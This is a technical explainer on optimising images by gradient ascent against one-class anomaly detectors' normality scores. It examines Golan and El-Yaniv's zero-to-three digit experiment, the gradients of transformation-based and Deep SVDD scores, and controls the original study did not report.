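# Optimising images against a one-class model's normality score, and what the results show about learned features

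## What does it mean to raise a one-class model's score by changing pixels?

A one-class model learns from examples of a single class and then rates how well any new input fits that class. Engineers use such models for anomaly detection when normal examples are plentiful but examples of faults are scarce or missing. For an image, the rating is called a normality score, and a higher score means a better fit. If the model is a neural network, calculus gives the effect of each pixel on the score, so one can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, recompute, and repeat. The final image scores higher than the original, and a person can compare the two to see what changed.

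### Learning from one class, scoring everything

Most of the questions here come from a digit experiment in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018). They trained a model on handwritten threes, then changed the pixels in images of zeros to raise the model's score, which turned the zeros into shapes like threes. The paper uses the standard set-up, in which the training set contains only images of one "normal" class, such as dogs. "Normal" here does not refer to the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Every image outside the class is an anomaly, whether it shows a cat, a truck or static. The model learns a function s(x) that assigns a real-valued score to any image x.

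Researchers usually build one-class test problems from labelled datasets. MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, yields ten problems. In each, one digit is normal and the other nine are anomalies. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still follows this protocol, with anomalous images only in the test data.

To turn a score into a decision, the user chooses a threshold λ, and the detector labels x normal if s(x) ≥ λ and anomalous otherwise. The best λ depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026), the threshold keeps false alarms below one in a thousand normal cases. Someone screening for dangerous faults might accept many more false alarms.

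Papers that compare detectors mostly avoid choosing a threshold and report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen normal image scores higher than a randomly chosen anomaly. Suppose three normal images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two anomalies score 0.6 and 0.3. The normal image scores higher in five of the six normal-anomaly pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. No threshold separates these five images perfectly. With λ = 0.65 the detector wrongly rejects the normal image at 0.4, and with λ = 0.35 it wrongly accepts the anomaly at 0.6.

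An AUROC of 100% means perfect ranking, and 50% is chance. Golan and El-Yaniv's detector averaged 88.8% on photographs of cats and dogs, with each animal in turn as the normal class, while the best competing method averaged 52.5%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores a detector gives to the images in the test set. A detector can rank real photographs almost perfectly and still give very high scores to strange images that no test set contains. Changing pixels to raise the score is a search through all possible images, including these strange ones, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee what the search will find.

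### The ascent loop

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. An MNIST digit is 28 pixels by 28, hence 784 numbers, which a programmer might scale to run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The gradient of the score, ∇s(x), is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as that one pixel gets brighter and the others stay put. For a small change δ to the image,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ,

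and among all changes of a given small length, the one along the gradient raises this estimate most. That gives the update rule

x ← x + η∇s(x),

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. Take an image of only two pixels, with gradient (0.5, −0.2) and η = 0.1. The step brightens the first pixel by 0.05 and darkens the second by 0.02, and the score should rise by about 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.029. The estimate is good only close to x. After the step the gradient is different, so the program computes it afresh and steps again.

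The starting image is one of four things to choose before running the loop. It may be random noise, a blank image or a real picture. The score usually has many separate peaks, and the starting image determines which one the ascent climbs. How much this changes the result varies. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that results depend heavily on the initial image. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit of networks trained on digits or on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. On 20 × 20 patches, this agreement broke down.

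The step size η is chosen by trial and error. The score rises slowly if η is too small, but if η is too large, the image moves outside the region where the linear estimate is accurate, and the score may fall.

The update rule can push pixel values outside the valid range of −1 to 1. The simplest remedy is clipping, which resets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below −1 to −1 after each step. Erhan and colleagues instead rescaled the whole image after every step to the average length (norm) of the training images. They also tried holding pixels to the valid range on MNIST and got worse results, but they wanted a pattern that characterised a unit and did not need it to be a proper picture. Clipping makes more sense for a one-class model, because the usual question is which images the model would accept.

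The last part of the procedure is the stopping rule. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation had nearly ceased to rise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, mention two other rules, which are to stop at a target value or after a set number of steps. A one-class model has a natural target value in the threshold λ, where the classification changes from anomaly to normal. Continuing past λ raises the image's normality score further, possibly above that of any real member of the class.

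Pixel-space gradient ascent resembles training and uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, to compute derivatives. But it adjusts a single image while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights, typically over many thousands of unchanging images. Because the weights don't change during gradient ascent, the result reflects the model as it was at the end of training.

### Where the method came from

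Erhan and colleagues named the technique activation maximisation in a technical report from the University of Montreal. They could display a network's first layer as pictures, because its weights connect directly to pixels, but had no such view of deeper layers. So they held the weights fixed and searched for the input that most activated a chosen unit. They worked with deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two kinds of network that can learn without labels. For some third-layer units in networks trained on digits, the search produced patterns they called pseudo-digits. They also fed each unit's optimised pattern to the other units, and found that most patterns mainly activated the unit they were optimised for.

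Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method, previously used on hidden units, to the outputs of an image classifier. Their network had learnt from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, so they knew in advance which category each output represented. They started with a blank image (all zeros) and changed its pixels to raise one category's score, while penalising large pixel values. The resulting images contained recognisable fragments of objects from that category, often several in one picture.

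Many of these images were nonetheless unreadable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) described the typical output as a collection of "hacks" that happen to raise the activation: extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. The paper added a step after each gradient step, such as a slight blur, to suppress these patterns. Such steps, called regularisers, make the images easier to read but have a drawback. Golan and El-Yaniv cite this paper for the gradient ascent they ran on digits.

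Activation maximisation is still in regular use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another from the first layer. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) compares the images it produces with heatmaps on ultrasound data. *SALVE* (2025) targets a feature that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the first. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce candidate images instead of optimising pixels directly.

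Bladon and Bent (2026) brought the method back to neuroscience in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, where they optimised images against a model that predicts brain activity. For a region that responds to faces, their images produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They take this as a sign that the method produces exaggerated stimuli rather than typical examples. Similarly, the image with the highest normality score need not look like an ordinary member of the class.

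### Three aims

People run this loop for quite different purposes, and the formula alone does not reveal which.

To show which images a model scores highly, researchers tend to start from noise or a blank image, so that any structure in the result has to come from the optimisation. They don't limit how far the image can move from its starting point, but they use penalties or blurring to discourage noise and keep the result legible.

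To deceive a model, one starts from a real image x₀ and keeps the change too small for a person to notice. A common method is projected gradient ascent, which pulls the image back after each step to within a fixed distance ε of x₀, so that ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The result is an adversarial perturbation, which succeeds if the score changes a lot while the picture looks the same. For someone studying the model's preferences, that would be a failure, but it can happen unintentionally. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ascent from a real photograph easily ends in an adversarial example, and that unconstrained ascent from noise often ends in meaningless patterns that strongly activate the network.

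To explain a single decision, the optimisation has to start from the image that was scored. The quickest method computes the gradient without taking any steps. Simonyan and colleagues did this and displayed the size of each gradient entry as brightness, which gives a saliency map of the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. The map does not show what the image should have looked like instead. Taking steps while penalising distance from the original produces a counterfactual, a nearby version of the image that the detector would have accepted. The change has to be small, but it must also be visible and make sense to a person.

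The digit experiment does not fit neatly into any of these. Golan and El-Yaniv started from real digits, as someone trying to fool the model would, and took 200 optimisation steps. But they wanted to know whether a high score indicates membership in the normal class, which is a question about what kinds of images the model scores highly.

### Why a normality score is an unusual target

Most of the experience with activation maximisation comes from classifiers with many classes, where an image can be optimised for a class's raw score, S_c, or for its softmax probability, exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw score because the probability can go up merely by pushing the other classes' scores down. When they tried the probability, the images were less striking. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in using the probability. An image optimised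 for the raw "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output as well, since the two antelopes look alike, while the probability favours features that hartebeest have and impala don't.

I doubt that either choice is right for every purpose, but both presuppose something that a one-class model lacks.

A model trained only on threes has one output. When optimisation starting from an image of a zero raises that output, the model has no "zero" output to show whether the image looks less like a zero, and no "eight" output to show whether it is starting to look like an eight. A person or a second model has to check. Some one-class models do contain a classifier. Golan and El-Yaniv's, for example, learns to tell which geometric transformation (a flip, a shift, a rotation) has been applied to a normal image, and its confidence supplies the normality score. But its outputs stand for transformations,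 not other kinds of object.

The target is also unusual because only the training sample defines "normal". A photograph of a dog is normal for a model trained on dogs but an anomaly for one trained on cats. Some benchmarks combine all classes but one into the normal set. *Testing the Test* (2026) describes a failure specific to this setup, in which whether a high or a low score marks an anomaly depends on which class is left out. Raising such a score would not reliably move an image towards the normal classes.

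Even when the training images all come from a single, well-chosen class, nothing in them marks which of their shared features matters. Handwritten threes share a shape, but they also have a typical stroke thickness, a position near the middle of the image and a black background. If thickening the strokes of a zero brings it closer to the training images by the model's measure, its score can rise even though the image still shows a zero.

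## What does the gradient of a normality score push an image towards?

Following the gradient raises whatever the score measures, which may be only loosely connected to membership in the normal class. For the transformation classifier that Golan and El-Yaniv used, the score measures how reliably the network identifies the transformation applied to each copy of an image. For Deep SVDD, another one-class model, it measures closeness to a fixed point in feature space. The two gradients behave quite differently, but either can lead to a maximum outside the normal class.

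### Building the transformation classifier

The method starts from a list of k geometric transformations, T₀ to Tₖ₋₁, where T₀ leaves the image unchanged. Golan and El-Yaniv use 72 (2 × 9 × 4) in their main experiments, each combining an optional horizontal flip, one of nine shifts (including no shift) and a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They also tried blurring, sharpening and gamma correction, which alters brightness, but dropped these because they made performance worse. They guess that such operations can erase important features.

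To build the training set, a program applies every transformation to every normal image and labels each copy with the number of the transformation. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so 72 transformations would give some 432,000 labelled copies without any labelling by hand. An ordinary image classifier then learns to predict the label. For each image it computes k numbers called logits, z₀ to zₖ₋₁, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

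yⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ).

Telling an upright dog from an upside-down one requires features such as the position of the head and legs. Golan and El-Yaniv expect some of these features to be specific to the normal class, here dogs, so that the classifier makes more mistakes on transformed trucks than on transformed dogs. The detector depends on these mistakes, because the classifier's confidence would not separate trucks from dogs if it identified the transformations of both equally well.

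To score a new image x, the program makes all k transformed copies, runs each through the classifier and reads off the probability of the correct transformation. The simplified score is the average of these probabilities:

n̂(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ [y(Tⱼ(x))]ⱼ.

Here y(Tⱼ(x)) is the list of probabilities for the jth copy, and the subscript outside the bracket picks out the jth entry. Suppose the normal class is threes and the only transformations are "leave alone" and "flip horizontally". For a new three, the classifier might give "unflipped" a probability of 0.98 on the original and "flipped" 0.96 on the mirror image, for a score of 0.97. A capital E opens to the right, as a mirrored three does, so the classifier might give the correct answers only 0.03 and 0.05, for a score of 0.04.

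Golan and El-Yaniv's full method adds a statistical fit. For each transformation Tᵢ, they collect the classifier's probability lists for the training images and fit a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The fit yields k positive parameters, αᵢ. The score of a new image is the log-likelihood of its probability lists under these fits, minus some constants:

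n(x) = Σᵢ (αᵢ − 1) · log y(Tᵢ(x)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula treats the k copies as independent, an assumption the paper itself describes as typically incorrect.

The simplified score always rises with the classifier's confidence in the right answer, whereas the Dirichlet score is high when the classifier's answers follow the pattern that was typical in training. If the classifier often confused two rotations of a round object during training, the Dirichlet fit reflects this, and a test image that causes the same confusion can still score well.

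Golan and El-Yaniv describe the simplified score as only slightly worse than the Dirichlet score. In *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, Bergman and Hoshen (2020) reran the method without the Dirichlet weighting and found a larger gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, average AUROC was 81.6% without the weighting and 86.0% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing, it was 79.8% without and 93.5% with. The result for sandals was 58.0 ± 29.4 without the weighting, so some runs must have been close to useless. The 200-step digit optimisation used the simplified score, which was the weaker of the two on these benchmarks.

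### The gradient of the simplified score

Each of the k terms in n̂ needs the chain rule twice, once for the softmax and once for the transformation.

Write u = Tⱼ(x) for the transformed copy and p for the probability the classifier gives to the right answer, yⱼ(u). When the logit zⱼ rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). When another logit zₗ rises, p falls at the rate p·yₗ. Combining these with the gradient of each logit gives

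∇p = p(1 − p) [∇zⱼ − Σₗ wₗ∇zₗ], where wₗ = yₗ/(1 − p)

and the sum runs over the wrong answers. The weights wₗ add up to 1. The bracket therefore contrasts the right answer's logit with a weighted average of the wrong ones, in which the most likely wrong answer counts most. With only two transformations it reduces to the gradient of zⱼ − zₗ.

This gradient refers to the pixels of the copy, and the program needs it for the pixels of x. A flip or a quarter turn only rearranges pixels, so one can write it as Tⱼ(x) = Pⱼx, where Pⱼ is a matrix that reorders a list of numbers. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by the transpose Pⱼᵀ, which puts everything back in its original place. In other words, the program works out how the mirrored copy should change and then un-mirrors the change. Shifts are a little messier, because some pixels leave the frame and Golan and El-Yaniv fill the gap by reflection.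 A pixel that has left the frame gets no gradient from that copy, while a pixel that appears twice gets the sum of two contributions. (Pⱼ is then no longer a pure reordering, but the transpose rule still holds.)

Altogether,

∇n̂(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) Pⱼᵀ [∇zⱼ − Σₗ wₗ∇zₗ],

with the bracket evaluated at the jth copy. Each step averages k changes, and these can conflict. Brightening a pixel may help the classifier with the original and hurt it with the mirror image.

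The factor p(1 − p) scales each copy's contribution. It equals 0.24 at p = 0.6 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 24 times less. This shrinking of the gradient is called softmax saturation. If the brackets are of similar size, the step depends mostly on the copies classified with intermediate confidence. An image whose copies all reach 0.99 will barely move at a fixed step size, even if its appearance could still improve.

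The score also saturates at the bottom of the scale, since p(1 − p) is again 0.0099 at p = 0.01. An anomaly like the capital E, which the classifier confidently gets backwards, therefore starts with a weak gradient even though its score has the most room to rise. Rescaling every gradient to a fixed length would restore the speed of the optimisation, but the copies would still be weighted unequally.

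### Why the Dirichlet score can keep rising

The Dirichlet score uses logarithms of probabilities, and this changes its behaviour near certainty. Take two transformations and one copy, and suppose that the fit gave α = 5 for the right answer and 0.2 for the wrong one (invented values). The copy then contributes

4 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p).

The slopes below show how fast each copy's term rises as the correct logit increases relative to the wrong one. They omit the factor 1/k in the simplified score.

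| p | Simplified score: slope | Dirichlet score: value | Dirichlet score: slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −1.31 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 3.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 7.37 | 0.80 |

As p rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the simplified slope falls by a factor of 24, but the Dirichlet slope falls by a factor of only 2.5 and then levels off at 0.8. Each tenfold cut in the probability of the wrong answer therefore adds about 1.84 to the Dirichlet score, which can grow without limit.

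The same happens whenever any entry of α is below 1. The coefficient α − 1 is then negative, and log y goes to minus infinity as the corresponding probability y goes to zero, so their product goes to plus infinity. The score does too, as long as the other probabilities stay away from zero. We should expect entries below 1 when a classifier does well in training, because its probabilities for wrong answers are then close to zero.

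In practice, the score cannot increase without limit if the program clips pixels to a fixed range, because the logits of an ordinary network then stay finite. But the highest score possible with clipped pixels may be far above that of any training image.

When all entries of α are above 1, the Dirichlet score has a different shape. If α = 3 for both answers, the contribution is 2 log p + 2 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, so a confident classification lowers the score. Raising the Dirichlet score can therefore push an image towards certainty or ambiguity, depending on the classifier's outputs for the training images.

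### Recognisable orientation and class membership

Neither score directly measures whether an image belongs to the class. The scores are related to class membership only because a network trained on transformed threes tends to make more mistakes on other shapes. Gradient ascent changes the image to remove those mistakes, and turning it into a three may not be the only way to do so. For example, a closing bracket opens to the left, as a three does, so a model trained only on flips might correctly label both the bracket and its flipped copy.

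Bergman and Hoshen describe this problem using Xₘ, the set of normal images after transformation m. The classifier estimates the likelihood that a transformed copy lies in Xₘ, divided by the sum of these likelihoods over all the transformations. A copy of an anomaly lies in none of these sets, so the ratio is zero over zero. The softmax still returns probabilities that add up to 1, but training did not determine what they should be. Bergman and Hoshen conclude that the scores of anomalies will have very high variance.

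Their own detector, GOAD, gives each transformation a centre in feature space and bases its probabilities on exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the centre. This has a similar weakness. If the squared distances to two centres are 100 and 103, the input is far from both, yet the nearer one gets a probability of about 95%, since e³ is about 20. So they add a small constant ε to every transformation's term, which makes the probabilities nearly equal far from the training data. In pixel-space gradient ascent, an anomaly that starts where ε dominates would get almost no gradient, because the score there is almost flat.

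Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images*, describe an extreme case that can arise when a model learns its own transformations. Each transformation may leave a signature that the classifier can identify whatever the input. The training loss then approaches its minimum but is the same for normal and abnormal inputs. The logits no longer depend on the image, so the pixel gradient is zero. Fixed flips and rotations don't degenerate in this way, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed transformations give excellent detectors for images. Still, a large shift of a digit on a black background comes fairly close to leaving such a signature, because the empty margin reveals the shift for almost any digit.

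Golan and El-Yaniv tested how much the choice of transformation matters. In each of three small tests, they trained a classifier on one MNIST digit with only two transformations and used one other digit as the anomaly. With eights as normal, threes as anomalies and a horizontal flip, the AUROC was only 0.646. An eight looks much the same in a mirror, so the classifier had little to learn from. When they swapped the digits, the same flip gave 0.957. When they returned to eights as normal and replaced the flip with a shift of 7 pixels, a quarter of the image's width, the AUROC was 0.919.

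The two tests in which eights were the normal class are the most informative pair, because only the transformation differs between them. Changing it took the AUROC from 0.646 to 0.919. A score that directly measured resemblance to an eight would not depend so heavily on whether the classifier had learnt about flips or shifts.

The shift result is also some evidence for the method. If the classifier had only checked which margin was empty, threes should have scored about as high as eights, and the AUROC would have been near 0.5. It must have relied on something that fits eights better than threes, though the AUROC doesn't show what. Each AUROC is a single figure for one pair of digits, without error bars, so I would put no weight on the difference between 0.957 and 0.919, but the gap between those two and 0.646 is harder to dismiss.

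### What would happen to a symmetric eight?

Golan and El-Yaniv report no gradient ascent on the flip-only model of eights, so what follows is an inference from the formulas.

Let x be a mirror-symmetric eight and F the flip, so that Fx = x. Because the two copies are identical, the classifier returns the same probabilities for both, q for "unflipped" and 1 − q for "flipped". The simplified score is therefore ½(q + 1 − q) = ½, whatever the network's weights. A blank image and a symmetric zero also score ½.

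Now let g be the gradient of z₀ − z₁ at x, the direction that makes the image look more "unflipped" to the classifier. The general formula becomes

∇n̂(x) = ½ q(1 − q)(g − Fg).

Flipping g − Fg gives its negative, Fg − g, so wherever the step brightens a pixel, it darkens the mirror-image pixel by the same amount. The first step therefore breaks the image's symmetry unless g is symmetric, in which case the image doesn't change.

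How the image changes would depend on how the training eights differ from their mirror images. Handwriting often slants, so the ascent might exaggerate a slant or thin out one side of a loop. The resulting lopsided figure would score above ½, and so higher on normality than the tidy eight it came from.

The Dirichlet score could have the opposite effect. If the classifier was so undecided about the training eights that every entry of α was 3, the gradient is proportional to g + Fg. This sum is symmetric, and the ascent preserves the symmetry.

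### Deep SVDD: distance to a centre

In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduce Deep SVDD, which uses no transformations. They train a network φ that turns each image into a short list of features, 32 in their MNIST experiments. Before training, they average the network's outputs on training images and fix that average as the centre c. They then adjust the weights to minimise the average squared distance from φ(x) to c, with a small penalty on large weights. They reason that a network can map many different threes close to one point only by extracting what the threes have in common.

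The squared distance is the anomaly score, so the normality score is

s(x) = −‖φ(x) − c‖².

Let J be the Jacobian of φ at x, a table with 32 rows and 784 columns that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. By the chain rule,

∇s(x) = −2Jᵀ(φ(x) − c).

Each row of J is a small picture that shows how to increase one feature. The formula adds up the 32 pictures, weighting each by how far its feature is from the centre. If one feature is off by 3 and another by 0.1, the first gets 30 times the weight. There is no saturation factor, so for a given J the gradient is proportional to the remaining distance from the centre.

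Some applications need a bounded score. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024), which generates counterfactuals for Deep SVDD and other detectors, replaces the squared distance d² with d²/(1 + d²). This multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 + d²)², which brings back a form of saturation for distant anomalies. For example, an image at a squared distance of 9 gets a gradient 100 times weaker than it would with d².

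The score s reaches its highest possible value, 0, at every input that φ maps exactly to c. Requiring φ(x) = c imposes 32 equations on 784 pixels, so if any solutions exist, one would typically expect very many, with no guarantee that they look like threes. At any image, there are also at least 784 − 32 = 752 independent directions in pixel space that leave all the features unchanged to first order, and the gradient has no component along any of them. A zero could therefore keep much of its appearance while its features move to the centre. With threes as the normal class, Ruff and colleagues report an average AUROC of 91.9%, but their test set contained only real digits.

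Training can also fail in a way that leaves no gradient. A network that maps every image to c minimises the distance term by making the average distance zero. Every image then scores 0, the AUROC is 50%, and J is zero everywhere. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that several design choices permit it. If training can move the centre, setting all the weights to zero is a solution. If a layer has bias terms, which are constants added to its output, it can output the same constant for every input, and later layers can turn that constant into c. A bounded activation function can have the same effect, because a unit stuck at its limit outputs a constant. Ruff and colleagues therefore keep c fixed away from the all-zero solution, remove the bias terms and use unbounded activations.

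*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two regularisers that allow the network to keep bias terms. One injects noise through an additional cross-entropy loss, and the other penalises the network when the variance within a batch of images falls below a threshold. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first deficiency of the original method. A partly collapsed network might give a usable gradient after rescaling, because a tiny gradient has a direction, but a fully collapsed network has a gradient of zero.

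### Density, energy and reconstruction scores

Other one-class models score an image by its estimated probability density or by how well they can reproduce it. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is low, and ascent on log p(x) moves the image towards a local peak in the model's estimate of that density. An energy-based model's energy stands for −log p(x), so lowering it has the same effect. A reconstruction model, such as an autoencoder, compresses the image and rebuilds it as r(x), and its normality score is −‖x − r(x)‖². In the simplest case, where r projects x onto the nearest point of a flat subspace, the gradient is −2(x − r(x)), which points from the image to its reconstruction. The score is highest for any image the model reproduces exactly, which can include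 anomalies. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* calls this "join blindness" and explains it geometrically. If the normal data lie on two lines through the origin, a linear model that reproduces both lines must also reproduce the whole plane that contains them. In the paper's digit example, the normal class is fours, fives and sevens, and a one can fall into the space between them, where the model reconstructs it with little error. If the error is exactly zero, the gradient is also zero and the ascent doesn't change the image.

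## What happened when this was done with handwritten digits?

Golan and El-Yaniv described the experiment in one paragraph and one small figure. They had already measured how well their detector ranks images. To find out whether a high score indicates membership in the normal class, they looked at how an image would have to change to score highly.

Golan and El-Yaniv trained a transformation classifier on the threes in MNIST, using "a few geometric transformations". They then optimised an arbitrary image of a zero with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the simplified score, which is the classifier's average confidence in the correct transformation. The figure shows two zeros, each next to its optimised image. Both zeros deformed, and they describe the results as resembling threes. They concluded that the classifier had learned features relevant to the normal class.

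They also ran 200 steps on images of threes. They expected these to keep their appearance, since a three already has the features that should produce a high score. The figure shows two examples with different orientations, and both looked roughly the same at the end as at the start.

The published evidence is therefore four pairs of images, judged by eye. The conclusion is narrower than the question that prompted the experiment. An opening on the left is a feature relevant to threes, but a classifier could learn it without learning the rest of the shape. A high score indicates membership only if high-scoring images are generally threes. The experiment does not show this, because each ascent finds only one high-scoring image, and others may look nothing like a digit.

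### Missing details

Golan and El-Yaniv do not report the step size, whether they used a regulariser or clipped the pixels, how they chose the images in the figure, or any score before or after the ascent. They tried one normal digit and one kind of anomaly. MNIST is not in their main benchmarks, so they give no AUROC for threes against all other digits. The closest figure is the 0.957 for threes against eights, from a classifier whose only transformation was the horizontal flip.

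They also refer readers to the wrong section of the paper for the simplified score. In section 5.5, which they cite, they only mention using it for another task, spotting foreign images in a labelled dataset with many classes. The definition is in section 4.2, where they add that they used the score in the preliminary stages of the research, so the digit images may date from then.

The most important omission may be the list of transformations. Golan and El-Yaniv list the 72 from their main experiments in an appendix but say that the digit experiments did not use this set, so "a few" could mean two or ten. The choice affects what results to expect. For example, if the only transformations were leaving the image alone and flipping it horizontally, a left-right symmetric zero would score exactly ½, and an ordinary three could score close to 1.

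If the transformations also include a vertical flip and a half turn, a three whose upper and lower halves match gives two pairs of identical copies. The vertical flip looks the same as the original, and the half turn looks the same as the horizontal flip. Because the classifier gives both members of a pair the same probabilities, its probabilities for the two correct answers cannot add up to more than 1, so the average over all four copies cannot exceed ½. The ascent could raise the score above ½ only by making the halves differ. Real threes are less regular, but the example shows that the starting scores depend on the list of transformations, which cannot be determined from the paper.

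The 200 steps may have been too few or too many, and without the step size or the scores, a reader can't tell whether the ascent had levelled off by then. Golan and El-Yaniv scaled pixel values to the range −1 to 1, so turning a black pixel white in 200 steps takes an average change of 0.01 per step. With more steps, the zeros might have become clearer threes or broken up into noise.

There is also no test on photographs. The detector's performance on photographs varied widely, from an average AUROC of 95.5% with horses as the normal class to 58.0% with non-insect invertebrates, a category that covers very different animals. Golan and El-Yaniv note that diversity within the normal class was a problem for their method. Handwritten threes are far more alike, so the digit result is a poor guide to what the ascent would do with a varied class.

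The missing settings can probably be recovered from Golan and El-Yaniv's public code. According to its README, the code includes all the experiments in the paper. An automatically generated index of the code, kandi's *AnomalyDetectionTransformations*, lists one function for optimising anomaly images and another for optimising normal images. These functions would be a better starting point for repeating the experiment than guessing the settings.

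### Why the changed zeros count as evidence

As the paper describes it, the procedure uses an image of a zero, a list of transformations and a network with fixed weights. None of these contains a picture of a three, and the network outputs only probabilities for the transformations, not images. If the zero takes on the shape of a three, that shape most likely comes from information about threes stored in the weights during training.

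The result would be less surprising if the unreported regulariser was a penalty based on examples of real digits, because that would add information about digits, whereas clipping or blurring would not. Golan and El-Yaniv mention no such penalty.

The zeros could have kept their shape as the score rose, or turned into noise, so their deformation is stronger evidence than a result that was bound to appear. Still, several other explanations could also account for why the two zeros deformed, and each suggests a control that Golan and El-Yaniv do not report.

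| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The network's design and the score formula produce such shapes without any learning | Repeat the ascent on an untrained network | Zeros still turn into threes |
| Training on any lopsided digit opens up a zero in this way | Train on another digit, such as six | Zeros still turn into threes |
| The zero supplies most of the three | Start from noise | No threes appear |
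| Viewers see threes because they expect them | Let an independent digit classifier label the results | It labels few of them as threes |
| The published zeros are unusual | Optimise every zero in the test set | Few zeros turn into threes |

An untrained network is the easiest control to run. Its weights are random, but its outputs still depend on the image, so the score has a gradient and the ascent will change the zero. This gives a baseline for how much an image changes when the weights hold no information about threes. The resulting image is unlikely to look like a three.

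The idea that any lopsided digit would score well is harder to dismiss. The classifier has to tell originals from mirror images, which requires some asymmetry, and a zero is nearly symmetric. Opening the zero on one side would make it asymmetric. If the opening is on the left, the result looks somewhat like a three, even if the classifier has learnt little about threes except which way they open.

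Training a second model on sixes would test this well. Turning a zero into a six takes about as little redrawing as turning it into a three, but the changes are different. Everything except the normal class would stay the same, including the network design, the optimisation loop and the starting zeros. If one model turns the zeros into threes and the other turns them into sixes, the training class must be responsible. This control would also show most of what an untrained network could, so it would be the best choice if there is time for only one control.

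A zero is an easy starting point because its top, bottom and right side already resemble the outer curve of a three. The ascent only has to erase much of the left side and pull the middle inwards. Starting from noise removes this advantage. If a three emerged from noise, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned the shape of a three. A failure would show little, because the score can have many peaks and ascent from noise often ends at a meaningless one. Starting from a one or a four, which share less with a three than a zero does, would be a useful intermediate test.

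Readers of the figure know which digit they are supposed to see, which can bias their judgement. A separate classifier trained on all ten digits would avoid this. But it has to choose one of the ten even for a meaningless shape, so it would need a "none of these" option, or people who don't know the normal class could check a sample. The same classifier could label the optimised version of every zero in the MNIST test set (roughly 1,000 images), which would address the worry about unusual examples.

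### Why the unchanged threes count for less

The threes behaved as Golan and El-Yaniv predicted, but an explanation much less favourable to the classifier predicts the same result. Softmax saturation weakens the gradient, so a three that starts near the maximum score will barely change, whichever features led the classifier to accept it. The same is true of a closing bracket if the classifier accepts that too.

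Reporting the initial scores would show how much of the threes' stability comes from having started with high scores. If they started at 0.99, their scores could barely rise. The result would be more interesting if they started at 0.7 and kept their appearance while other images with the same initial score changed.

One could also rescale the gradient so that every image moves the same distance per step, or start from non-threes that score as highly as threes. If those non-threes also stay unchanged, the stability is not specific to threes.

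The choice of optimiser also affects the argument. Golan and El-Yaniv trained their networks with Adam, which divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's recent size, but they describe the image optimisation only as gradient ascent. If they used Adam there too, a weak gradient alone would not explain why the threes stayed stable, and that stability would deserve more weight.

Even plain gradient ascent left the threes unchanged while changing the other digits, so its steps can't have added a fixed amount of distortion to every image.

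### Later experiments of the same kind

No one appears to have published a replication of the zero-to-three experiment, either with threes or with another digit as the normal class. Several later works report similar experiments with other models.

Some papers explain a score without changing the image. *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier features* (2018) shows gradient maps for anomalous digits. With ones as the normal class, the maps for sevens highlight the middle of the image, where a one has its stroke, and the bright parts of the seven outside it. These maps give roughly the same information as the first step of gradient ascent, which would move the image towards a one, but they don't show what the image would look like after 200 steps. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* uses heatmaps for a model trained on zeros. The real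 images that the model scores as most normal are closed and regular, while many of the highest-scoring anomalies resemble ones.

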